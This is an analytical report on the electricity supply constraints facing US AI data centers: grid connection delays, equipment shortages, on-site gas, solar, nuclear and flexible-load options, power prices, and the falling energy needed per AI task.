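A major transmission line commonly takes about ten years to complete, and most of that time goes to permits and negotiations with landowners. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, began seeking approval in the 2000s and did not start building until 2023. Construction took only two to three years. No federal agency plans the national network as a whole. The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) draws on more than 120 recent reports but, by design, does not recommend particular solutions.

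Substations need large transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission network and the customer. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at about 128 weeks in mid-2025, and at 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant. Before the pandemic, buyers usually waited about a year. Manufacturers build them largely by hand to each customer's design, so output rises slowly even when prices are high.

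Gas turbines have become just as hard to get. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large turbines, expected to have about 80 GW of orders and reservations by the end of 2025. That is four years of output at the roughly 20 GW a year to which it was raising production. At that rate, supplying the 253 GW of gas plants in American queues would take GE Vernova more than twelve years, and it also has customers in the rest of the world. According to Interconnection.fyi, the developer of Chestnut Run, a planned gas plant in Ohio, had a place in PJM's fast-track process for new plants but has asked FERC to waive the rules because of the turbine shortage.

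Building data centers, substations and power plants also takes electricians, often the same ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year until 2034, most of them to replace people who retire or change jobs. An apprenticeship lasts four or five years, so people who start training now will qualify after most of the data centers planned for 2030 are due to open. Data center developers can afford to pay more than utilities and power plants, so they will probably draw electricians away from them.

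### Local opposition

Residents have objected to data centers over noise, water, farmland and electricity bills, and local governments control much of the land. Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, which is run by the security firm 10a Labs. DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications.

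Utility executives have changed how they talk about data centers. Executives at Sempra, Oncor's parent company, supported the Texas pause and said the state needed lasting solutions as public opposition grew (Penrod 2026, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*). After the November elections, utility executives who used to promote their data center pipelines talked to investors about affordable bills, other sources of growth and good relations with the incoming officials (Lutz 2026, *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*).

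If a county refuses a data center, the developer can build in another county or state, but moving takes time, and the new site starts at the back of another utility's queue for grid connections. Local opposition is therefore more likely to delay AI capacity by a year or two than to reduce it permanently, unless whole states adopt pauses like Texas's and keep them in place longer.

### Federal rules and the PJM auction

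States have traditionally regulated how utilities connect their customers, while FERC handled power plants and transmission. Very large loads complicate that division because one data center can affect the transmission network as much as a power plant does. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write rules for loads above 20 megawatts. In June 2026, FERC concluded that most grid operators' rules for large loads were insufficient and directed the operators to write new ones suited to their regions (Utility Dive). The operators still have to write those rules, so the decision will do little to help a developer who needs power in 2027.

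Congress is considering a different change for power plants. Texas lets a plant connect after a study of only the nearby network if the plant accepts that ERCOT may reduce its output when lines farther away are full. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee credits this approach with connecting projects about two years faster than the rest of the country. Its bill, the Grid Connection and Congestion Management Act, would require other grid operators to offer something similar. Texas also has cheap open land and few permit requirements, which probably explain part of the difference in speed.

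PJM has the most visible shortage. It holds auctions in which power plants commit, usually years ahead, to be available when demand is highest. In the December 2025 auction, for the year beginning in June 2027, the price reached its cap of about $333 per megawatt per day, up from $29 for the year beginning in June 2024. Even at the cap, PJM secured 6.6 GW less than it needed to meet its reliability standard.

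For a data center with a peak draw of 1 GW, the capped price is about $122 million a year, or 2 cents per kWh at 70% utilization. An AI company can easily afford that, but every other customer in the region pays the same price, which helps explain why electricity bills are a political issue.

### Does the United States have enough electricity?

Some analysts think the United States can already generate enough electricity for its data centers and the difficulty is getting it to the right place. Most of the remedies in RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* concern permits, connections and better use of existing lines. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, in *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, likewise blames poor planning, slow permits and too little use of flexibility, but says demand from data centers makes all of these problems worse.

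American power plants have spare capacity in most hours of the year. Demand averaged about 518 GW in 2025 (4,536 TWh over 8,760 hours) and reached about 760 GW in the highest hour. Power plants that can meet that peak could supply roughly 240 GW more in an average hour, far more than the 90 GW of new data center capacity that S&P expects by 2030.

The Texas grid's record peak demand in July 2026 was 9.4 GW higher than its peak in July 2025. The grid operator, ERCOT, issued only two notices that month, one about a solar storm and one about a planning program that had not finished running, and neither was about a power shortage (ERCOT, 2026). Yet data center developers were waiting for permission to connect that summer.

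But a data center also runs when demand is highest and the spare plants are already in use. PJM's auction fell short because the region has too few plants for those hours, and new lines inside the region would not fix that. PJM closed its queue to new requests for years while demand grew, so connection delays in 2022 contributed to the shortage of generation for 2027.

New plants also face obstacles besides the queue. By Berkeley Lab's count, 536 GW of the waiting capacity already had a draft or signed interconnection agreement at the end of 2025, about ten times what developers complete in a year. Most of these projects are not yet under construction, and many still need a buyer for their power, a loan, a land-use permit or a turbine.

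Delivery is therefore the better explanation for the next two or three years in places like Texas, where plants can meet the peak and approvals are slow. In PJM, generation at the peak is already short. Elsewhere it could become short around 2030 if data centers grow as fast as S&P expects and turbine makers do not expand much further. Whether the limit is delivery or generation, the main effect on AI is delay. In the one-gigawatt example, a year's delay would mean losing as much work as about 5 million people do in a year. Many developers have therefore looked for ways to get power sooner.

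## Getting power without waiting for the grid

Electricity from a plant beside a data center usually costs more than grid electricity. AI companies pay the difference because electricity is a small part of their costs and each month of delay costs them a lot of revenue.

### What AI companies can afford to pay

Epoch AI modeled the yearly cost of a typical American AI data center with 1 GW of computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 14% to the equipment's electricity use, and the equipment draws 71% of its maximum on average, so the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of the $8.5 billion total. Most of the rest goes to servers, networking equipment and buildings.

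Electricity's share of the total depends on how long the servers last and on the local price of power. If the servers last only three years, the total rises to $13 billion a year and electricity's share falls below 5%. theCUBE Research's *The Fifth Pillar with a Hard Hat* cites an estimate of about 9% for a cluster of 24,576 H100 chips at Meta. Business customers of this kind in Ireland, where prices are the highest in the European Union, pay about 30 cents per kWh. At that price, electricity would be about a fifth of the total in Epoch AI's model.

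Suppose an AI system uses 0.25 kWh to do work that would take a person an hour and is worth $30. The work is worth $120 per kWh, about 1,400 times the electricity price in the model. The data center can't collect all of that, because the customer wants to save money. If the customer pays a tenth of the value, or $3, the data center takes in $12 per kWh, compared with a total cost of about $1.20 per kWh to build and run it. The margin depends on how much energy the work takes. At 2.5 kWh, the same $3 would only just cover the data center's costs, most of which would still be for chips.

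Actual revenue supports a similar conclusion. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that a company renting out AI chips earns $10 to 12 billion a year per gigawatt. A company that earned $11 billion and spent $7.9 billion on everything except electricity could pay up to 44 cents per kWh, five times the price in Epoch AI's model, without losing money.

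A company that sells its own model's output can pay far more for electricity. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that these sales bring in up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $14 per kWh. This is probably a best case, since AI companies also use many of their chips for training, which earns nothing directly.

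Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a data center of this size costs about $5 billion. If the data center earns $100 billion a year, its revenue would cover that in under three weeks. At $11 billion a year, it would take about five and a half months. Paying twice the normal price for electricity would cost the data center an extra $590 million a year, but opening a year late would cost it at least $10 billion in revenue. Higher prices therefore do little to reduce how much electricity AI companies want. They get less than they want because they can't get a turbine, a permit or a grid connection in time.

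### Who pays when prices rise

An increase of one cent per kWh would add about $70 million a year, or less than 1%, to the costs of Epoch AI's data center. The average American household uses around 29 kWh a day (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so the same increase would cost it about $106 a year.

It is less clear whether data centers have raised household bills so far. Ostrovsky describes a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which states with faster demand growth tended to have lower average retail prices. A utility with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales. States with many data centers, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

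Wholesale power prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Joseph Bowring, who monitors the PJM market, also attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in costs from four recent capacity auctions to data centers, according to theCUBE Research. He estimated this by modeling what the auctions would have cost without data centers.

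ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) attributes rising electricity prices to market rules rather than data centers, because similar growth in data centers has not produced similar price increases everywhere. In some regions, utilities pay generators a reservation fee based on forecasts of demand. Texas relies less on forecasts, and its prices rose about as much as the national average. But market rules and data centers can both be responsible, since the fee rises when developers announce large projects that raise the forecast.

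Technology companies have offered to pay for their own power, and several planned to sign a pledge at the White House in March 2026. Axios' *When (any) price is right* (2026) explains that the offer costs them little because power makes up no more than 7.6% of capital spending on data centers, by McKinsey's estimate. The pledge can protect households from the cost of a new substation, but it does less to protect them from higher prices in a regional market such as PJM's.

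### Gas plants at the data center

Engineers call generation on the customer's side of the electricity meter "behind the meter". Some sites use it as bridge power, running on gas until they are connected to the grid and then keeping the generators as backup. Others plan to stay off the grid permanently or to use the grid only as backup.

Large combined-cycle plants burn the least gas per kWh, and S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) found that they outperform solar panels with batteries for on-site supply. But the turbines have the longest waiting lists, and construction takes another two years or more. Developers therefore buy smaller machines. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures at the end of 2025:

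| Equipment | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from jet engines | $1,700 to 2,000 | 18 to 36 months | 30 to 60 MW |
| Small industrial turbines | $1,500 to 1,800 | 12 to 36 months | 5 to 50 MW |
| Piston engines | $1,700 to 2,000 | 15 to 24 months | 3 to 20 MW |
| Fuel cells | $3,000 to 4,000 | Weeks to install | 0.3 MW |

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They cost about twice as much, but Bloom Energy, the main supplier, delivered a system to Oracle in 55 days, according to theCUBE Research.

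On-site gas power also costs more to run. Rabobank, cited by theCUBE Research, estimates 10.1 to 10.7 cents per kWh in the fifth year, compared with 8.6 cents from the grid. For the data center that uses 7.1 TWh a year, this adds $110 to 150 million a year, less than 2% of its total cost.

Part of the extra cost comes from spare generators. The American grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, and an off-grid site needs spares to come close. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a 200 MW data center with 26 engines of 11 MW each, or 286 MW. Twenty-three run at about 80% of capacity, so the rest of them can make up the lost power if one fails, and the other three allow for maintenance. A 1.4 GW data center in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 GW of engines, though most of the extra capacity is for cooling on the hottest days.

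Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140 MW data center in Memphis online in 122 days by powering it with gas turbines and engines mounted on trucks. It later put the power plant for a second data center across the state line in Mississippi, where the turbines could run for up to a year as temporary equipment without an air permit. In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with 1.2 GW of capacity. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, who found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods near the first site after the turbines arrived.

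Other AI companies have followed with larger projects. The table uses figures from Holbrook and colleagues; Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the research firm Cleanview; and Industrial Info Resources' *Behind-the-Meter Power Generation Increasingly Prevalent at U.S. Data Centers*.

| Site | Company | On-site power | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis | xAI | 1.5 GW of turbines | Running by the middle of the year |
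| Shackelford County, Texas | OpenAI | 2.3 GW of engines | Close to starting in September |
| Armstrong County, Texas | Google | 0.93 GW of turbines | On order for an off-grid site |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Oracle and OpenAI | 2.45 GW of fuel cells | Court paused the air permit process in August |
| GW Ranch, Texas | Pacifico Energy | 1.3 GW of turbines | Due for completion in 2028 |

Most of the announced capacity is at an earlier stage than these projects. Thomas counted 59 American data centers that plan to build about 90 GW of their own power. By mid-2026, about 2 GW was running, three-quarters of it xAI's. Developers had started construction on about 1% of the total and had permits for another 36%. He expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later. Worldwide, 2 GW of on-site gas power was running in March and 114 GW was planned, according to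 Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

Equipment orders are better evidence than announcements because buyers pay deposits. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. But some buyers don't yet have a site for their turbines, and there is now a resale market for places in the manufacturers' queues. In one sale, the buyer paid 46% more than the factory price once all the costs were included.

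### Permits and pipelines

Under federal rules, most gas plants need a full air-quality review if they could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant in a year, and the review can take years. With good pollution controls, a plant emits about 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh, so one running all year would reach 250 tons at about 259 MW, roughly a quarter of what a gigawatt data center needs.

In November 2025, the developers of Project Jupiter applied for permits for two separate plants and promised to limit how much each one ran, so that each would emit less than the 250-ton threshold. New Mexico's regulator decided that it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold, so the developers lowered the limits. After about 7,155 public comments and plans for a hearing, they withdrew the applications in April 2026. They then redesigned the site around fuel cells, which cut expected nitrogen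 oxide emissions by 92%. In August, the state's supreme court paused the new permit process.

The site also needs a gas pipeline, which its builder had agreed to open on August 15, 2026. By that date the builder didn't have an approved route, and it moved the opening to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power in mid-2028. Full power would then come two and a half years after the application, which is faster than many grid connections but much slower than xAI's 122 days.

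A data center off the grid also has to balance its own supply and demand moment to moment. At xAI's first site, the chips' power draw jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out a turbine's shaft. The company installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings.

### Solar panels with batteries

Solar panels need no gas pipeline or air permit, and developers can buy them quickly. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Nevada since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup. A data center would lose power for about 70 hours a year at that rate, compared with about 6 hours on the average American grid. Many training jobs could tolerate these outages because they can restart from a saved copy.

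Supplying a constant 1 GW load would take 4 GW of solar panels, which would cover 20,000 to 28,000 acres at five to seven acres per megawatt. The site would also need at least 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night, and more panels or a backup generator to get through a cloudy week in December. The electronics that connect the panels and batteries can't supply the surge of current that ordinary circuit breakers need to detect a short circuit, so the site needs extra equipment to provide it.

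For the next few years, batteries will probably matter most as a supplement to gas or the grid. Liberty Energy, which builds gas plants for data centers, says its customers install about half as much battery power as gas power. In March 2026, Michigan regulators approved a utility's contracts for nearly 1.4 GW of batteries to help supply an Oracle data center, according to S&P Global.

### Nuclear power

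The fastest nuclear option is to buy power from a reactor that is already running. Amazon has a contract with the power company Talen for 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. The contract gives Amazon a reliable supply but adds no electricity to the grid, so other customers have to replace what the plant used to sell them.

Restarting a closed reactor adds electricity. In 2024, Constellation agreed to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft, and in 2025 NextEra agreed to restart the 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa for Google by early 2029. The owner of the 800 MW Palisades plant in Michigan is also restarting it, though mainly for other customers. The three plants total 2.25 GW, and almost no other closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

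New reactors will take longer. Kairos Power started building its Hermes 2 reactor in April 2026 and aims to finish it in 2030. Several companies are developing small modular reactors, which would be built from factory-made parts, but no such reactor in the West has yet supplied a grid. Published estimates put their construction cost at about $3,500 to $4,800 per kW, two to three times that of gas engines. The expected price of power from one American project had reached $89 per megawatt-hour before its developer, NuScale, canceled it. An AI company could afford that price, but it can't buy a reactor that will be running in 2028. Even the chief executive of a reactor company wrote that no single option is fast, reliable and large enough (Irish (2026), in *The grid will fall short of AI’s power needs*).

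### Connecting sooner by using less at peak times

A data center that promises to use less power during the grid's few busiest hours of the year can use spare capacity the rest of the time, and may not have to wait for new equipment.

Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, estimated how much new demand the grid could take on this basis. They studied 22 grid areas that cover 95% of the country's peak demand:

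1. For each area, they took the highest summer and winter demand between 2016 and 2024 as the most the system could supply in that season.
2. They added a constant new load to every hour of those nine years.
3. Wherever the total exceeded the seasonal limit, they counted the excess as electricity the new customers would have to give up.
4. They increased the new load until that electricity reached a chosen share of what the new customers could use in a year.

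| Electricity the new customers give up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 |

At the 0.25% level, the cuts are equivalent to about 22 hours of complete shutdown, spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load. Cuts last 1.7 hours on average. In 73 of the 85 hours, the data centers keep at least half their power.

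Very little work is lost this way. The one-gigawatt data center in the example would provide 9.8 billion worker-hours a year, and 0.25% of that is about 25 million. If flexibility let the data center open one year sooner, the gain would be about 400 times the yearly loss.

The 76 GW estimate could be too high because the study left out transmission lines, which may already be full near a particular site, and how quickly power plants can change their output. It also applied the summer limit to spring and autumn, when owners shut many plants for repairs, so some of the spare capacity in those months doesn't exist. On the other hand, it didn't count the reserves that grid operators keep above the highest demand they have seen.

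Demand has also grown since 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in June 2026 that the country's spare capacity was close to zero and would turn negative in 2027. The estimate covers customers who want full power at the busiest hour, so it doesn't contradict the Duke study. Having less spare capacity makes flexibility more valuable, since a data center that requires constant power would need new power plants.

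The idea is more developed in plans than in practice. By March 2026, Google had contracts with five utilities to reduce its demand by up to 1 GW. In Phoenix, Emerald AI, Oracle and a local utility say their pilot cut a group of chips' power use by 25% for three hours while still keeping its promises to users. That is about the average cut in the Duke study, but the worst hours would need deeper cuts. The Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026) recommends that states let flexible customers move ahead in the queue if they sign a binding contract that sets how much they will cut, how fast, for how long and for how many hours a year.

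Regulators are beginning to require large customers to accept the power cuts that Duke's researchers wanted to reward. A 2025 Texas law requires customers of 75 MW or more that connect from the end of that year onward to let the utility cut their power in an emergency. In August 2026, PJM asked federal regulators to let it cut power to new customers of 50 MW or more that have not secured their own generation by June 2027. These customers would lose power before PJM calls on the customers it pays to use less.

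Owning a generator doesn't always exempt a customer from these rules. In July, Texas ruled that a 525 MW customer next to a 265.5 MW wind farm must be able to completely stop drawing power within 30 minutes, without being paid for it.

### Building abroad

A company that can't get power in Virginia can look for it in another country, since users hardly notice if an agent runs 5,000 miles away. In May 2025, the Emirati company G42, OpenAI and others announced a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. Business electricity in Finland costs less than a third of what it does in Ireland.

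But many countries with good connections also limit data centers. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 and has since released capacity in small amounts, most recently 300 MW plus another 200 MW for operators that use green energy. Ireland decided in December 2025 that new data centers must provide generation or storage equal to their maximum draw from the grid and get at least 80% of their yearly electricity from new Irish renewables. In July 2026, Israel stopped processing large connections for 140 days, when requests had reached about 27 GW on a grid with an average load of about 9 GW. American companies also need export licenses to send advanced chips to some countries, including the Emirates, so building abroad can mean needing an export license instead of approval for a grid connection at home.

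### Data centers in orbit

A computing satellite needs no grid connection or county approval, and in the right orbit its solar panels stay in sunlight almost all the time. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip in November 2025. Google announced plans that month to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

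The difficulty with putting data centers in orbit is the mass of the equipment. Satellites can shed heat only by radiating it. A panel at 60 °C that radiates from both sides loses about 1.25 kW per square meter, so 1 GW of chips would need about 800,000 square meters of radiators. It would also need about 2.5 million square meters of solar panels. If the whole system weighed 20 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram. At $200 per kilogram, which Google's researchers think launch prices could reach by the mid-2030s, it would cost $4 billion, slightly less than a gas plant for the same data center. Solar power in orbit is therefore unlikely to supply gigawatts this decade.

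### How much these routes have added

The grid still powers most AI. By the end of 2026, on-site gas will power about 3 GW of American data centers. All the world's AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Solar and battery sites that run mainly on their own power add only megawatts, and restarted reactors will add at most about 2 GW by 2029.

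That could change by the end of the decade. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to at least double each year for several years. Doubling each year from 3 GW would give 6 GW at the end of 2027 and 24 GW at the end of 2029. Tripling each year would give 81 GW by the end of 2029, about as much as companies have already ordered.

Growth that fast would run into shortages that also affect the grid. On-site plants need the same transformers and electrical switchgear as substations, and data centers use much of this equipment inside their own buildings. On-site plants also need electricians and mechanics, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the data center industry to be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Building the electrical rooms in factories would cut the hours that licensed electricians spend on site by about 85%, so the worker shortage may ease sooner than the transformer shortage.

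Data centers compete with utilities most clearly for large turbines. If a data center buys one that a utility wanted, the total supply of electricity stays the same, but the data center gets it first. Piston engines and fuel cells are more likely to add to the total, because utilities rarely buy them. Their makers are also expanding faster than turbine makers. Caterpillar plans to make nearly three times as many large engines as in 2024, and INNIO, which makes the engines for the Shackelford County site, plans to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

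## How fast the energy needed per task is falling

Companies can also get more work out of AI by using less electricity for each task. In the formula for AI's yearly hours of work, halving the energy per worker-hour-equivalent raises the total as much as doubling the power supply, without new turbines or permits. The savings come from better chips, numbers stored in fewer bits, sharing chips among more users, smaller models, and agents that take fewer steps.

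### Chips that do more per joule

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the number of operations the best AI chips can do per joule doubles about every two years (a kWh is 3.6 million joules). The H100 can do up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. In 2026, Epoch AI still gave a rate of roughly 40% a year. Google's chips have improved somewhat faster. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's newest chip was 30 times as efficient as the first one it offered to outside customers. That first chip reached customers in 2018, so the gain is about 60% a year.

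Data centers also hold older chips, but most of their computing power is new. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that growth were steady, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old, and the average installed chip would be about a year behind the newest.

Arithmetic per joule understates the gain for language models, because chips spend so much time waiting for memory. NVIDIA's B200 does 47 to 82% more arithmetic per watt than the H100 at the same precision. But Oviedo and colleagues note that it produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per chip when running the model Llama 3.1 405B on the industry benchmark MLPerf. The B200's rated power is 1,000 watts against the H100's 700, so tokens per joule roughly doubled.

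Agents benefit even more from faster memory and faster links between chips. In November 2026, Jason Li reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If arithmetic per joule also rose 40%, agent work per joule rose about 2.5-fold. This estimate is rough because the 40% is a long-run average and may not fit the chips sold that year.

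NVIDIA claims much larger gains. It reports a more than tenfold gain per watt for Vera Rubin, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product, on software that its engineers tuned. Such ratios also tend to be largest at high speeds that the older system can barely reach, so a provider that runs agents at lower speeds would gain less.

### Shorter numbers

Engineers can round a model's parameters so that each uses fewer bits, a technique called quantization. The open model Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 1,000 at 8 bits and 500 at 4 bits. With fewer bits, a chip fetches less data for every token and can multiply the numbers with simpler circuits.

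On the H100 chip, storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 multiplies output by 1.4 to 2.4, according to Oviedo and colleagues. They expect even shorter numbers on newer chips to multiply it by a further 1.5 to 3, if the answers stay as good. Rounding loses information, so developers have to check the quality of the results, and Google trains some models to prepare them for rounding. Providers can't repeat this saving for long, because numbers that are already 4 bits long can be halved in length only twice more.

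### Sharing the chips

Epoch AI worked out how much batching saves on a GB200 NVL72, the 72-chip rack that came before the GB300, running Kimi K2.6. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000:

1. The calculations for one user take about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's time, including both reading the input and writing the answer.
2. Loading the parameters once for each of the 1,000 output tokens takes about 869 milliseconds in total, however many users share the rack.
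3. Fetching each user's cached tokens adds 0.5 milliseconds.
4. The rack can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so a batch takes as long as the slower of the two.

With B users, a batch therefore takes 1.5B or 869 + 0.5B milliseconds, whichever is larger.

| Users sharing the rack | Time for the batch | Rack time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 ms | 870 ms |
| 10 | 874 ms | 87 ms |
| 100 | 919 ms | 9.2 ms |
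| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1.5 ms |

Beyond about 869 users, calculation becomes the limit, and adding more users brings no further savings. With 25,000 input tokens, which is closer to what agents send, this happens at about 130 users.

The fourth step depends on a method called chunked prefill. While the chips wait for the data they need from memory to write one group's answers, they calculate the prefill for the next group. Without this overlap, the batch of 869 would take 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3. Real systems don't reach these speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, its estimate of the rack's output fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

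Those totals include a gain from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves the large model a pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

Linking 72 chips into one machine also saves memory. Nine separate eight-chip servers would each need a copy of Kimi K2.6, and together the copies would fill 4,500 of the rack's 13,400 gigabytes of fast memory. The linked chips need only one 500-gigabyte copy, which leaves more memory for users' caches. Some providers also run prefill and decode on different chips, each set up for its task. Oviedo and colleagues estimate the gain from this at 1.4 to 2.3 times.

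### Smaller models and fewer steps

Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a process called distillation. The small model can do many of the same tasks with far less calculation. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that this cuts energy use by a factor of 5 to 10. They note that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, performed about as well as other models three to five times their size. Providers can also send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. In tests that Oviedo and colleagues cite, this kept 97% of the quality at a quarter to half of the cost.

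When an agent takes half as many steps, it re-reads only about a quarter as many cached tokens, so its electricity use falls by more than half. Models can also learn to write less while they reason, and some techniques shorten the reasoning by up to 40% with little loss of accuracy.

Oviedo and colleagues estimated how much all these improvements could reduce the energy needed to answer a typical chat question with a large model. They counted only methods that providers already use or could adopt within the next generation of chips or models.

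| Source of the saving | Range of gains | Median energy per question, starting from 0.31 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |
| Serving methods | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Models | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh |

The researchers expect a combined gain of 8 to 20 times. This is less than the 125 times found by multiplying the top of each range, because the methods overlap and few providers would get the best result from every one. If the combined gain took two years, it would average 2.8 to 4.5 times a year.

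### Google's 33-fold fall

The largest fall a company has measured in its own data centers was at Google, where Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier.

Google's figures imply that the energy used by the median prompt fell from about 8 Wh to 0.24 Wh in the year to May 2025. Eight Wh is a lot for a chat question, and part of the fall may come from how Google defines the median, which is the average energy per prompt of whichever model served the middle prompt. If a large model uses 5 Wh per prompt and a small one 0.3 Wh, raising the small model's share of prompts from 45 to 55% cuts the median 17-fold, but cuts the average over all prompts only from 2.9 to 2.4 Wh.

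Google hasn't published the shares, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from such a switch. The measurement also doesn't hold answer quality or the kind of question constant. It is good evidence that a provider can cut the energy chat uses very quickly, but weak evidence about agents.

### The Stanford study

*Intelligence per Watt*, a Stanford study by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), used about a million chat and reasoning questions to compare models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. It measured the share of questions each model answered well and the power the chip drew. From 2023 to 2025, the share the best small model answered well rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the number of good answers per watt rose 5.3-fold.

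The gain per joule, which also accounts for how long the chip runs, was 18-fold, or about 4.2-fold a year. Models contributed a factor of 3.1 and chips a factor of 5.9.

Neither part quite measures efficiency at fixed capability. The 3.1 is the ratio of the two success rates, so it mostly reflects questions that the older model could not answer. The 5.9 compares Apple's M4 Max, from 2024, with an NVIDIA workstation card from 2018. Spread over six years instead of two, that gain is about 34% a year, close to Epoch AI's trend for large chips. The study also ran the questions one at a time and measured only the AI chip, so its results are little evidence about energy use in a busy data center.

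### Why a fall in price is not an equal fall in energy

Prices are easier to find than energy figures, and they have fallen faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, also from Epoch AI, puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 24.5-fold a year on a set of math problems and 3.2-fold on a harder set.

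Two formulas show how price and energy can part ways:

price = t × c / (1 − m)

energy = t × w

Here t is the chip time a task takes, c is the cost of an hour of chip time, m is the provider's gross margin, and w is the power that the chip and its share of the building draw. Better models and serving methods reduce t, which lowers price and energy by the same proportion. Newer chips also lower both by about the same proportion, because AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 and their performance per joule has grown about 40% a year.

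If a provider's margin falls from 70% to 40%, its prices halve with no change in its electricity use. A provider can charge a high margin on a new model until rivals match it, which happens within months. Margins can also rise, as Anthropic's did, and then costs fall by more than prices.

Benchmark results may also overstate how fast the energy needed per task is falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general. A small model that matches an older large one on a test may need more attempts on a real job.

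Epoch AI's example of a PhD-level science test lets us roughly separate the fall in price from the fall in energy use. Scoring 75% on the test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

1. OpenAI's o1, a leading model in January 2025, cost $60 per million output tokens, so 30 cents bought about 5,000 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a large model uses 3.9 Wh to write that many.
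2. If the later price of 0.04 cents just covered the provider's costs, and 7% of those costs were electricity at 8.34 cents per kWh, each question used about 0.34 Wh.
3. Energy therefore fell about 12-fold. If the provider kept half the price as margin, it used 0.17 Wh, and the fall was 23-fold.

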